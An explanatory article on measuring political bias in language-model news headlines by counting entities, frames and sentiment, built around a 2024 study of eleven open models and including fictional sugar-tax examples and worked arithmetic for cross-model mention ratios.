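# Comparing how language models cover the same news topic by counting entities, frames and sentiment

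## Entities, frames and sentiment as things to count in news text

When two language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write about the same news topic, they may name different people, stress different sides and describe the same person in a different tone. To measure these differences, researchers collect many texts from each model, use software to count the names, angles and attitudes in them, and compare the totals. Most of the categories come from research on newspapers and are years older than the models. Researchers are usually looking for political bias, though a difference in counts is not enough to show it.

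Suppose that two models each write three headlines about a tax on sugary drinks, which a health minister called Halloran has proposed. Minister, tax and headlines are all fictitious. The first model writes:

- Sugar Tax Will Cost Families £90 a Year, Says Treasury
- Small Shops Fear Losses as Treasury Publishes Sugar Tax Figures
- Stubborn Halloran Presses On With Sugar Tax Despite Job Warnings

The second model writes:

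- Doctors Welcome Sugar Tax as Child Tooth Decay Climbs
- Sugar Tax Will Cut Diabetes, Says World Health Organization
- Halloran Faces Down Drinks Lobby to Protect Children's Health

All six headlines could be true of the same tax, but the two sets give different impressions, which the method breaks down into three counts. One count is of named entities, which are persons, organisations, places or other things that a text refers to by name. The first model names the Treasury twice and never names the World Health Organization, while the second names the World Health Organization once and leaves out the Treasury. Another count is of frames, roughly the angle a headline takes. The first model writes about money every time, and the second writes about health. The last count is of target sentiment, the positive, negative or neutral attitude that a text expresses towards one named target. Halloran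 appears once in each set, so a count of names shows no difference, but he is described as stubborn in one and brave in the other.

### What framing means

Researchers in political communication most often use the definition of framing from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). By this definition, people who frame an issue "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" than the rest, which favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what someone should do about it. Information is salient if an audience is likely to notice and remember it. Writers can make it so by repeating it, placing it prominently or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, and included condemnation of the rebels and a recommendation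 that the US support the other side.

Entman's account of framing raises two problems for counting. First, a frame depends as much on what a text omits as on what it includes. Entman observed that American news coverage of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two options, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Counting what a text contains can reveal a missing option only if another text in the comparison includes it. Second, Entman criticized researchers who add up positive and negative statements and treat the balance as the meaning of the text. This method gives a remark in the last paragraph the same weight as the opening line. The problem is smaller for headlines because they are so short, but for longer texts the criticism applies to much of the counting described below.

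### The fifteen frame dimensions

Entman's definition does not provide a list of categories for coders to mark. Before 2014, researchers who wanted categories often wrote a new list for each issue. One such list, for the American death penalty debate, had codes for whether executions deter crime and whether the courts make mistakes. These lists are detailed, but they can't be used to compare coverage of the death penalty with coverage of smoking. There were also general schemes, such as the division between stories about single cases and stories about wider trends, but these reveal little about the substance of a debate.

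In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) proposed an in-between approach with fourteen broad frame dimensions, plus "other", meant to fit any policy issue. Researchers can group narrower frames under these dimensions. For example, "innocence" in the death penalty debate goes under fairness and equality. The team brainstormed categories while reading newspaper stories and blog posts, and revised them as they tested them on front pages, television news, blogs and tweets and presented them to colleagues and at conferences. The examples in the table are about the sugar tax.

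| Frame dimension | What it covers | An angle on the sugar tax |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Costs, benefits and other money matters | The yearly cost to a family |
| Capacity and resources | Whether the staff, money, space or systems exist to carry a policy out | Too few inspectors to collect the tax |
| Morality | Religious or ethical duty | A duty to protect children |
| Fairness and equality | How burdens, rights and rewards fall on different groups | Poorer households pay a larger share of income |
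| Constitutionality and jurisprudence | What the constitution and the courts allow government or individuals to do | A court challenge to the power to levy it |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | Particular policies and whether they work | Whether warning labels would do better |
| Law and order, crime and justice | Enforcement, offences and punishment | Fines for shops that evade it |
| Security and defense | Protection of a person, group or nation from a threat | Army recruits too unfit to serve |
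| Health and safety | Illness, health care, public safety | Diabetes and tooth decay |
| Quality of life | Effects on daily routine, happiness and community | The loss of a cheap treat |
| Cultural identity | A group's customs and values | Sweet tea as a local tradition |
| Public opinion | Polls and general attitudes | Most voters oppose it |
| Political | Parties, lobbying, deals and elections | Which party gains from the row |
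| External regulation and reputation | Relations with other countries or states | A trade dispute with a sugar exporter |
| Other | Anything that fits none of these | |

The list was broad enough for the stories its creators tested it on, which covered immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Boydstun and colleagues found that coders chose "other" as the main frame in at most 1.5% of stories on any issue. This does not show that the boundaries between the dimensions are clear, or that the dimensions suit news from outside the United States. Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Media Frames*, had two annotators apply the scheme to 300 Brazilian news articles. The annotators never used cultural identity and tended to fall back on general labels such as economic. They also disagreed over some similar pairs of dimensions, such as crime and legality. The team still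 judged the dimensions broadly usable abroad if the instructions include local examples.

Two claims can share a frame dimension but differ in stance, meaning whether they support or oppose a position. For example, the claim that a country should take in people in need and the claim that immigrants corrupt its morals both fall under morality. This is why Boydstun and colleagues coded an article's tone separately from its frames. Counting dimensions also misses framing that works through wording alone. Entman took his best-known illustration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. Both descriptions are about health, so a coder who counts dimensions would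 record no difference between them.

### The Media Frames Corpus

Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, applied the scheme to articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers, most of them published between 1990 and 2012. Nineteen undergraduates coded the articles. They highlighted the passages that suggested a dimension, then chose one primary frame for each article and one for its headline. The batches add up to 20,037 articles, the figure that Kwak, An and Ahn (2020) give for the corpus in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*. However, the last batch re-coded immigration articles from the first, so the number of different articles is lower. The corpus matters here because software can learn from its labelled examples and then code collections too large for a team of students, such as the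 1.5 million articles to which Kwak, An and Ahn applied the same frames.

The students often disagreed. Two who read the same *Denver Post* editorial marked exactly the same passages as economic, but one labelled its opening call for better immigration policy as policy prescription and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as real information about how differently people read a text. That is fair for newspapers and their readers, but it is a problem when comparing two models. Students' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article, so two models can appear to differ just because different students labelled their articles.

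Researchers report agreement between coders with measures that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa takes the share of items that two people labeled the same way, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible difference, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. If two coders agree on 80% of headlines and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, which Card and colleagues used, has the same scale but also handles more than two coders and missing labels. Daffara and colleagues note that this alpha never exceeded 0.70 for the primary frame. For the exact passages that students highlighted, average values were between 0.08 and 0.23, though the instructions gave little guidance on where a passage should start and end.

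### Names and attitudes

Named entity recognition (NER) software finds named entities in a text and labels their type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a competition between such systems and gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". A correct system labels U.N. as an organisation, Ekeus as a person and Baghdad as a location. The competition's fourth type, miscellaneous, included adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as a car rally.

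NER returns strings of characters, so a researcher still has to decide that "U.N." and "United Nations" are one entity before counting. It also misses people whom a text mentions without naming. In *NewsMTSC*, a collection of news sentences with sentiment labels, Hamborg and Donnay (2021) found that searching only for names would miss about 30% of the relevant mentions, including pronouns such as "she". The loss is probably smaller in headlines, which have little room for pronouns.

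Measuring sentiment towards a particular target takes more care than measuring a text's overall mood. Take the sentence "Halloran worked through the night to rescue families from a flood that had already killed forty people." A program that counts good and bad words would probably score this grim sentence as negative, but it is clearly positive towards Halloran. Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) reported in *Sentiment Analysis in the News* that automatic systems usually rated people negatively for merely appearing in bad news, such as reports on the 2008 financial crisis, even when they were trying to help. A sentence can also have several targets, as in "Halloran Faces Down Drinks Lobby", which is positive towards the minister and negative towards the lobby.

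Sentiment is harder to classify in news than in product reviews because reporters seldom state their attitude outright. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (Hamborg, Donnay and Gipp, 2021) reports that sentiment in news depends more on context and on the reader. In 50 sentences that Hamborg and Donnay examined from their own collection, 42% conveyed a judgement through a quotation and only 14% through loaded words. They had told their annotators to take the author's point of view and to rate the attitude to the person, not the event. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.74 on the sentences they kept, but 0.50 when they counted every answer, including those from workers who had failed the quality checks. The higher figure therefore describes the clearer cases, and a model's output will also contain unclear ones.

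Three sentiment values also describe a portrayal only coarsely. Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*, instead label each entity as protagonist, antagonist or innocent, with 22 finer roles such as guardian, tyrant and scapegoat. These roles can identify a victim, who doesn't clearly fit on a scale from positive to negative, but they are harder to annotate than sentiment.

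### From a prompt to a comparison

Applied to language models, the method runs in five steps.

1. Researchers fix a prompt, for example a request for ten headlines on a topic, and give it to every model in the same words. Otherwise a difference in the answers might come from the question.
2. They sample many outputs from each model. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so three headlines, as in the sugar tax example, show very little about its habits.
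3. They run the extraction tools: NER for the names, a classifier for the frame dimensions and another for the sentiment towards the entities that come up most. Each tool makes errors of its own.
4. They aggregate the results into mentions per entity, the share of outputs with each frame, and the share of mentions that are positive, negative or neutral.
5. They compare these figures with a baseline.

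*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps together to headlines that eleven models wrote on fourteen political topics.

The meaning of a result depends on the baseline. The cross-model average is the mean count over all the models in the study, known as the panel, and it shows which models are unusual within that group. Human-written text, such as newspaper coverage of the same topic, shows how a model differs from journalists, who have slants of their own. A search engine's results show what a user would have found by searching instead. If the researchers give the model source material, they can use that material as the baseline to see what the model kept and dropped. The ideal baseline would be a reference text that names the right people and gives each aspect its due weight, but Bang and colleagues judged a reliable one too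 hard to design at scale and compared the models with one another instead. This is reasonable, but if every model in the panel leaves out the same thing, as American news left out negotiation with Iraq, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

### Difference, bias and intended bias

Results of this kind can support three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

The weakest claim, that the outputs differ, is statistical and holds if the gap between two models is larger than random sampling and tool errors would produce. The claim that an output is biased also needs a standard for what fair coverage of the topic would contain. In the sugar tax example, the counts show that one model writes about cost and the other about health. They do not show how much attention each deserves, and people who disagree about the tax will probably disagree about that too. The counts also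 do not show an effect on readers, since, as Entman pointed out, a frame can be present in a text without influencing the audience.

The strongest claim is that a developer or operator deliberately introduced the bias. The field's vocabulary can obscure this question of intent. Bang and colleagues, who cite Entman among their sources, describe framing as the "deliberate selection" of information to shape perceptions. But Entman wrote that communicators' framing judgements can be "conscious or unconscious", and he located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Counting entities, frames and sentiment examines only the text. A model may keep naming the Treasury because someone instructed it to or because the news stories it learned from did the same, and the headlines could be identical in both cases.

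## Eleven models writing headlines on fourteen political topics

Bang and three colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology combined all three counts in their 2024 study of political bias. Their eleven models date from 2023 and the developers have since released newer ones, so the figures are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. They are still useful as a demonstration because the team printed enough of the headlines for readers to check some of the interpretations.

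All eleven are open models, which anyone can download and run. They come from seven families: LLaMA2-chat (7B and 13B), Vicuna (13B and 33B), Yi-chat (6B and 34B), Falcon-instruct (7B and 40B), Solar-instruct (10B), Mistral-instruct (7B) and Jais-chat (13B). The numbers in parentheses give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Bang and colleagues describe Yi, a Chinese model, and Jais, an Arabic one, as the exceptions in a panel that otherwise learned mostly from English text. Jais is less of an exception, though, because *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), its developers' own paper, reports training it on twice as much English as Arabic.

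### The request and the headlines

Each model received the same request, "Write 10 news headlines about the topic of", followed by a topic and a note on formatting. The request contained no article, date or country. Ten of the topics were issues: reproductive rights, immigration, gun control, same-sex marriage, the death penalty, climate change, drug prices, public education, healthcare reform and social media regulation. The other four were events: Black Lives Matter, the Hong Kong protests, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the dispute between South Korea and Japan over the Liancourt Rocks, a group of islets. Bang and colleagues drew the topics from earlier research on political bias, from the Pew Research Center and from AllSides, a website that rates the bias of news outlets. Both organisations are American, and gun control and healthcare reform are debated much more in the United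 States than in most countries.

The team chose headlines because they condense an article and set its tone, and because earlier work had found them to be good indicators of framing bias. They collected 1,000 samples per topic from each model, or 154,000 in all. In the examples they printed, each sample is a single headline and each answer contains ten, so 1,000 samples would take only about 100 requests. The ten headlines in an answer are not independent, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Stock phrases also recur. For example, "Celebrities Speak Out in Support of Same-Sex Marriage" appears word for word among the examples for both Vicuna 33B and Yi-chat 34B. Small differences between models are therefore less reliable than they would be with 1,000 independent headlines per topic.

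### What is said and how it is said

Bang and colleagues treat the writing of a headline as two steps. Given an instruction, the model settles what to say (the content) and how to say it (the style), and then puts both into words:

instruction → content and style → headline

Nobody can observe content and style directly inside the model, so the team inferred them from the headlines, using two tools for content and two for style.

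| Half | What the tool looks for | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Named entities | A version of BERT, an older Google language model, with further training on the CoNLL-2003 data |
| Content | Frame dimensions | GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with a prompt listing the fifteen dimensions and allowing more than one per headline |
| Style | Target sentiment towards the entities that come up most | A classifier with training on NewsMTSC |
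| Style | Biased wording | A classifier with training on BABE, a set of sentences in which experts had marked biased wording |

The two-step scheme sorts measurements, and the study provides no evidence that a model really works in these stages. Content and style also overlap, because some of what the study counts as style is a choice of which story to report. For example, one of LLaMA2-chat 7B's headlines was "Same-Sex Marriage Ban Struck Down in Another State". A sentiment classifier might well mark it as negative towards the ban, but the negativity comes from the event, and a reporter with no view on the matter could have written the same words.

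The split also shows why Bang and colleagues could not use an ideal text as a baseline. For each topic, such as immigration, they would have needed a list of what headlines ought to mention and an unbiased way of phrasing it. Instead, they took the ten entities that each model mentioned most on a topic, averaged the mentions over all eleven models and reported how far each model was from that average.

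The sample headlines suggest that the whole panel may have left out most of the opposition to same-sex marriage. Of the 44 headlines the study prints on the topic, four from each model, only one, from Falcon-instruct 40B, reports an argument against it: "Critics argue that same-sex marriage undermines traditional family values". The team picked these examples, so they can't show how common such arguments are in the full set. But if the other 10,956 headlines on the topic were like them, the comparison would miss the shared omission and show only that Falcon was slightly unusual.

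### A separate test for stance

Bang and colleagues tested stance separately, because neither half of the scheme shows which side a model's headlines favor. They tested only the ten issues and left out the four events because they did not want to decide for themselves what the sides were.

They first asked each model for headlines that took a side, such as "Pro same-sex marriage" and "Anti same-sex marriage" headlines, to use as reference points, or anchors. A program called SentenceBERT then turned every headline into a list of numbers, in such a way that headlines with similar meanings get similar lists. For each ordinary headline, the team found the most similar anchor on each side and noted how similar it was. They averaged these similarities over all the headlines and took the difference:

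stance score = | average similarity to "pro" anchors − average similarity to "anti" anchors |

Suppose a model's headlines have an average similarity of 0.70 to the "pro" anchors and 0.60 to the "anti" anchors. The model's score is then 0.10 in favor of the position, which would appear in the study as 10%. This percentage is the difference between the two averages, not the share of headlines that took a side. If the difference was not statistically significant at the 1% level, the team labelled the model neutral.

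Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue came out neutral, but with 1,000 headlines even a slight gap can pass a significance test, so a non-neutral result may reflect only a small leaning. On reproductive rights, five models came out in favour, five against and one neutral, with an average score of 3.07%. The scores are more informative where they are large and most models agree. Bang and colleagues found the models generally closer to the liberal side on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform. Individual models were less consistent. Falcon-instruct 40B was conservative on reproductive rights and immigration but supported same-sex marriage with a score of 19%. LLaMA2-chat 13B supported reproductive rights (7.4%) but opposed immigration (14%).

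Two models from the same family, LLaMA2-chat 7B and 13B, also had different stances on three of the ten issues. Both supported same-sex marriage, but the smaller model scored 3.3% and the larger one 23%. Part of that gap could come from the anchors, which each model wrote for itself so that they would reflect what it knew about the topic. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that one model's anchors may be more extreme than another's. Two models could then write identical ordinary headlines and still get different scores. Bang and colleagues also note that using two anchors simplifies issues with more than two sides.

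### Courts, countries and a model that names few of them

The models differed most clearly in the entities they named. On same-sex marriage, LLaMA2-chat 7B named the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, in headlines such as "Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage". Yi-chat 34B named the court far less often, along with Australia and the US. Bang and colleagues read this as a difference in emphasis.

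The study lists the ten entities that three of the models mentioned most on this topic. They fall into two groups, which suggests a more basic difference.

| Model | Places, people and institutions | Other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat 13B | US, Ireland, Australia, California, Supreme Court, Obama, Pope Francis | Same-Sex Couples, States, 50 States |
| Jais-chat 13B | UAE, US, Canada, Oklahoma, New York, Senate, Supreme Court | Same Sex Marriage Bill, Same Sex Marriage Ban, Same-Sex Marriage Ban |
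| Yi-chat 34B | Supreme Court | LGBTQ, LGBTQ+, Same-Sex Couples, Same-Sex Marriage Movement, Same-Sex Marriage Laws, Same-Sex Marriage Bill, Same-Sex Marriage Ban, International, International Perspectives |

Yi-chat 34B's list contains no country or person because its headlines are closer to essay titles than to news. Samples such as "The Evolution of Same-Sex Marriage Laws" and "Same-Sex Marriage and the Fight for Equality" report no event for a country or person to take part in. A model that writes this way will fall below the average on almost every name, so its low counts are not evidence that it plays down the Supreme Court or Australia in particular. By contrast, the smaller Yi-chat 6B wrote headlines about Taiwan, Canada and Australia legalising same-sex marriage.

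The table also shows that the software defined entities loosely. It counted "International Perspectives", which few readers would call a name. Jais's list has the marriage ban twice, once with a hyphen and once without, and Yi's has both "LGBTQ" and "LGBTQ+". Splitting an entity this way divides its count between two spellings and takes a place in the top ten from another entity. The software may also have merged different courts under "Supreme Court", since Vicuna 33B wrote about Brazil's and Yi-chat 6B about California's. Whether these mentions added to the American court's count depends on how much of each name the software extracted.

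American names were common across the models. On immigration, "US" was the most frequently mentioned entity for most models, and Trump was in the top ten for all but two. Over all topics, "US" made the top-ten lists 27% of the time. This figure probably understates the American share, because it leaves out presidents, states and phrases such as "50 States". Bang and colleagues call the focus on the US disproportionate and worry that it could skew a user's view of topics that belong to no particular country. But they wrote the prompt in English and took the topics partly from American sources, so some of the focus may come from the study itself. Judging whether the focus is disproportionate also requires an estimate of how often the US should appear, or at least how often it appears in English-language news on the same topics.

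### Frames and tone

The models differed less on the frame dimensions. Bang and colleagues compared four models on same-sex marriage and found broadly similar profiles, with the largest differences on fairness and equality. The models may cover the issue in much the same way, but it is equally possible that the dimensions are too broad to show the differences. Headlines about legalisation in Ireland and in Brazil, for example, would probably get the same labels.

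A narrower count did find a difference between two of the models. Legalisation featured in 32% of LLaMA2-chat 13B's headlines on same-sex marriage and in 15% of LLaMA2-chat 7B's. The paper links this to their stance scores of 23% and 3.3% respectively, and treats headlines such as "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" as support. But that headline states a fact, and an opponent of same-sex marriage could have written it. SentenceBERT compares meanings, and one of the study's "pro" anchors is "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry". A model that often reports legalisation will score close to such anchors whether or not its wording is favourable. The stance score may therefore partly measure how often a model reports good news for one side.

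Other headlines are worded to favour one side. LLaMA2-chat 13B wrote "Love Knows No Gender: Same-Sex Couples Embrace Marriage Equality", which no news agency would put on a neutral report. The sentiment classifier detected positive sentiment towards same-sex couples, LGBTQ people and the marriage movement, and negative sentiment towards the ban. Bang and colleagues point out that this fits the stance test, in which Jais-chat, LLaMA2-chat 13B and Yi-chat 34B all favoured same-sex marriage. The agreement is reassuring about the tools, but it is not independent evidence of a political leaning, because the team applied the classifier and the stance test to the same headlines.

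The rate at which the classifier flagged headlines for biased wording varied widely by topic. It flagged 0.5% of Jais's headlines on same-sex marriage and 18.8% of those on the death penalty, with an average of 4.11% across all topics. Most models had their highest rates on climate change, followed by the death penalty, and same-sex marriage had the lowest rates overall. A single average per model would hide most of this variation. It would also be hard to tell whether a high rate came from the topic or the model, because a plain headline about an execution contains grimmer words than one about a wedding, and the classifier may react to those words.

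Larger models were not more neutral. The classifier flagged 1.9% of Yi-chat 6B's headlines and 3.8% of Yi-chat 34B's, and the smaller model also accounted for four of the panel's twelve neutral stances. Falcon-instruct 7B had slightly lower bias than the 40B version, though Bang and colleagues call that difference negligible. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule about size, but they show that using a bigger model does not reliably remove the bias that these tools measure.

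### A topic without an event

The prompt gave each model only a topic, so the model had to recall something from its training data or make something up. Vicuna 33B wrote "Ireland Votes to Legalize Same-Sex Marriage", and Falcon-instruct 7B wrote "UK Parliament Passes Same Sex Marriage Bill". Both events happened, but years apart and in different countries. Two editors given the same request would probably also have thought of different stories. When two newspapers cover the same event, a difference in the names they print is a difference in how they covered it. Here, the counts also depend on which event each model wrote about, and only how a model tells a story is close to what people usually mean by slanted coverage.

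The study's example linking names to stance has this problem. On the death penalty, Mistral-instruct, Solar-instruct and Yi-chat 6B often mentioned Pope Francis, and the stance test had labelled all three as opponents of capital punishment. Solar wrote "Pope Francis Calls on Nations to Abolish Death Penalty, Citing Inhumanity". Bang and colleagues conclude that the entities a model mentions reflect its political stance.

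But Pope Francis did oppose the death penalty, publicly and repeatedly. The Vatican's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018) records that he approved a change to the Church's official teaching, which now calls the death penalty "inadmissible" and commits the Church to its abolition worldwide. Winfield (2018), in *Pope Francis says death penalty is 'inadmissible,' changes Catholic Church teaching*, reported the change for the Associated Press on the day the Vatican published it. Francis had also urged abolition in a 2015 address to the US Congress, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Pope Declares Death Penalty Unacceptable in All Cases* (2018). If a model was trained on news text, his name would have appeared there alongside the death penalty many times, nearly always on the side of abolition. The model could repeat that association without any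 leaning of its own.

The stance test can't settle the matter, because it used the same headlines. A headline in which the Pope calls for abolition is similar in meaning to the anchors that oppose the death penalty, so every such headline pushes the score towards opposition. The Pope's name and a score towards opposition would therefore appear together even if the model had only reproduced the news. Mistral and Solar also named the Pope in their sample headlines on same-sex marriage, which suggests that they may just name him often.

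Even so, a model gives a selective picture if it keeps producing headlines about the Pope instead of other true stories about the death penalty, such as an execution, a poll showing public support or a state bringing the punishment back. A researcher could check whether news coverage explains the pattern by counting how often newspaper headlines on the death penalty name him. It probably does if the newspaper and model rates are about the same, but not if he appears in 2% of newspaper headlines and 10% of a model's. The cross-model average can't distinguish these cases, since all eleven models learned from past text and may reproduce the same patterns.

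Bang and colleagues also link the entity "Family of Murder Victim", which the same models mentioned often, to Pope Francis's position. But the phrase could just as easily appear in a headline calling for an execution. An entity count records that the family appears, but someone has to read the headline to learn what the family wants.

### Headlines about things that never happened

Jais featured the United Arab Emirates prominently in nine of the fourteen topics (64%), and no other model did anything similar. Yi, by contrast, consistently brought up a Chinese matter on only one topic, drug prices, with the headline "China Announces Measures to Regulate Pharmaceutical Prices". Bang and colleagues suggest that a second language may shape what a model writes about, but the contrast between Jais and Yi shows that a second language alone is not enough. *Jais and Jais-chat* reports that the developers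 also added nearly 29,000 questions and answers about the UAE and its region to Jais's later training, about 0.3% of the examples used at that stage.

All four sample headlines from Jais on same-sex marriage are about the UAE. One is "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so". This is false, as the UAE does not recognise same-sex marriage and its federal law criminalises sex between people of the same sex. Other models in the panel often wrote headlines about a country legalising same-sex marriage, usually one that had done so. Jais may have followed the same pattern and inserted the UAE because it had learned to mention that country.

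The study's measures missed the most obvious problem with these headlines, which is that they are false and would badly mislead a gay couple planning a move to Dubai. The entity count showed a focus on the UAE, and the sentiment classifier rated Jais's headlines as neutral towards the country. The stance test put Jais in favour of same-sex marriage, and the classifier for biased wording gave it a rate of 0.5%, its lowest on any topic. Each result may be correct on its own terms, but together they describe a model with a regional focus, a liberal stance and careful wording.

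Bang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not consider how hallucination, the production of false content, affects the measurement of bias. When a prompt doesn't specify an event, hallucination does more than add a few bad data points, because a count of names doesn't distinguish leaving out a real fact from inventing a false one. If a model names the UAE in 200 headlines, a researcher would want to know how many describe something real before calling the pattern a slant in news coverage. Checking each headline by hand would be slow, but a sample of a few hundred would give a usable rate.

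Bang and colleagues also warn that their findings apply only to headlines on politically sensitive topics, and that the strength of a model's bias may differ in other tasks, such as writing book titles. They had worded this more loosely in the preprint of March 2024, where they first presented the work. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) points out that newsrooms use language models to write or suggest headlines. The warning is still fair, because a journalist who asks for a headline normally has an article for it. The article determines the event and most of the names, so the model only decides which names to put first and how to describe them. Under those conditions, a model that stood out in this study might write headlines much like those of other models.

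### Newer models

Bang and colleagues released their code so that others could repeat the study, but no one seems to have published a rerun on newer models. At least one of the original models has a direct successor, which *Jais 2* (2026) describes as larger, with better data and "deeper cultural grounding". It would be easy to use the original prompt to test whether the successor still mentions the UAE on most topics.

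Researchers have since reused the headline task and parts of the method. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* used headlines to test how five later models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat, framed political news, and drew on 14 news organisations from across the political spectrum. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin analysed 10,850 full news articles written by seven models. They found that a left-leaning bias persisted, with neutral articles rare even when the models worked from a balanced set of opinions. This makes it less likely that the liberal lean found in 2024 was specific to headlines, although the 2024 study and *Fair or Framed?* measured lean differently.

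Later evidence gives less reason to expect large models to be neutral. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models' positions with those of German parties, using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that shows voters which parties they agree with. They found a bias towards left-leaning parties that was strongest in the larger models, whereas Bang and colleagues had found only that size did not guarantee neutrality. The results are compatible, but a model can give left-leaning answers when asked to agree or disagree with statements without writing left-leaning headlines. Exler and colleagues also found that the language of the questions affected the models' political views, which is a reason for caution about the results for Jais, an Arabic model that the Hong Kong team tested with an English prompt.

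*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) is the closest follow-up to the 2024 study. Four newer models wrote roughly 444,000 headlines on eleven topics in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, and a version of GPT-3.5 again assigned the same fifteen frame dimensions. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on morality frames, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured policy frames. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem caution that their entity and sentiment tools were trained mainly on English, so the counts in the five languages may miss local expressions.

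Two changes make these results hard to compare with the earlier ones. Nadeem and colleagues asked the models for 1,000 headlines in favour and 1,000 against on each topic in each language. The headlines therefore show which arguments and names a model uses to argue an assigned side, but not which side it would have favoured if left alone. They also calculated prominence differently, by dividing the mentions of an entity by the mentions of all entities in the same set of headlines. If a model names the Supreme Court 50 times among 400 entity mentions, the court's prominence is 12.5%, whatever the other models wrote. In the 2024 study, the corresponding figure would change if the panel of models changed.

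## Comparing entity counts with the cross-model average, worked through with numbers

Researchers can only tell whether 200 mentions is high or low by comparing it with another count. Bang and colleagues compared each model's counts with the average over their eleven models. This takes a single division, but the result depends on which models are in the panel, how the researchers sampled the headlines and which names they chose.

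Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, each write 1,000 headlines about the sugar tax from the earlier example, and name the health minister, Halloran, 200, 100, 60 and 40 times respectively. The minister, the models and the figures are fictitious.

### The mention ratio

The mention ratio is one model's count of an entity divided by the cross-model average for that entity. If c is the model's count and the panel has M models, then

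r = c / m, where m = (sum of all M counts) / M

The average for Halloran is (200 + 100 + 60 + 40) / 4 = 100, so the ratios are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D.

Adding Model E, which never mentions Halloran, lowers the average to 80 and raises B's ratio from 1.0 to 1.25, although B's headlines have not changed. A very high count has the opposite effect. If A had named Halloran 800 times, the average of the original four models would be 250 and B's ratio would drop to 0.4. The median of those four counts would stay at 80, so the median is a safer baseline when one model's count is far from the rest.

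These shifts follow from the definition. The ratios in a panel always add up to M, so one can rise only if others fall, and none can exceed M. If only one model names an entity, its ratio is 4.0 in a panel of four and 11.0 in a panel of eleven, whether it names the entity 3 times or 300.

### Leaving a model out of its own average

A's 200 mentions are half of all the mentions in the panel of four, so A is partly compared with itself. This pulls its ratio towards 1. The remedy is to compare A with the average of the other models only. If a model has ratio r, it accounts for r × m of the M × m mentions in the panel. The other M − 1 models therefore average m(M − r) / (M − 1), and the ratio to that average is

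r(M − 1) / (M − r)

For A this gives 2.0 × 3 / 2.0 = 3.0, the same as dividing 200 by the average of 100, 60 and 40. In a panel of eleven models, a ratio of 2.0 means a much smaller gap, because it gives only 2.0 × 10 / 9, or about 2.2. Bang and colleagues report that LLaMA2-chat 7B named the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average of all eleven models, which means it named the court a little over twice as often as the other ten did on average.

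Leaving each model out of the average it is compared with moves its ratio further from 1, unless the ratio is exactly 1 or 0, in which case it does not change. D's ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.33. The order of the models stays the same, so the correction matters most to readers who compare studies with different numbers of models.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied how often two models give the same wrong answer. For each pair among their 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. A researcher who only wants to compare the entity counts of models A and B does not need an average, because A's count divided by B's is 2.0 whatever the other models' counts are.

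### Several models from one family

Developers often release a model in several sizes. Suppose A's developer also offers a smaller version, whose output also mentions Halloran 200 times. Adding it to the panel raises the average to 120, so A's ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.67 and B's falls from 1.0 to 0.83. A's count now looks closer to normal, and B's looks low, because two models from the same developer are raising the average. Leaving out only A does not solve this, because the smaller version stays in.

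Researchers can deal with this by averaging within each family first and then across families, which brings the baseline back to 100. Or they can leave A's whole family out of the average, in which case A's ratio is 3.0 however many other models the family has. The choice is relevant to Bang and colleagues' panel, in which four of the seven families have two models each and the other three have one.

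The evidence is mixed on how much models from the same family have in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the multiple-choice answers of 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guesses. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate and a shared base architecture about 8, other factors being equal. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found that models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other pairs.

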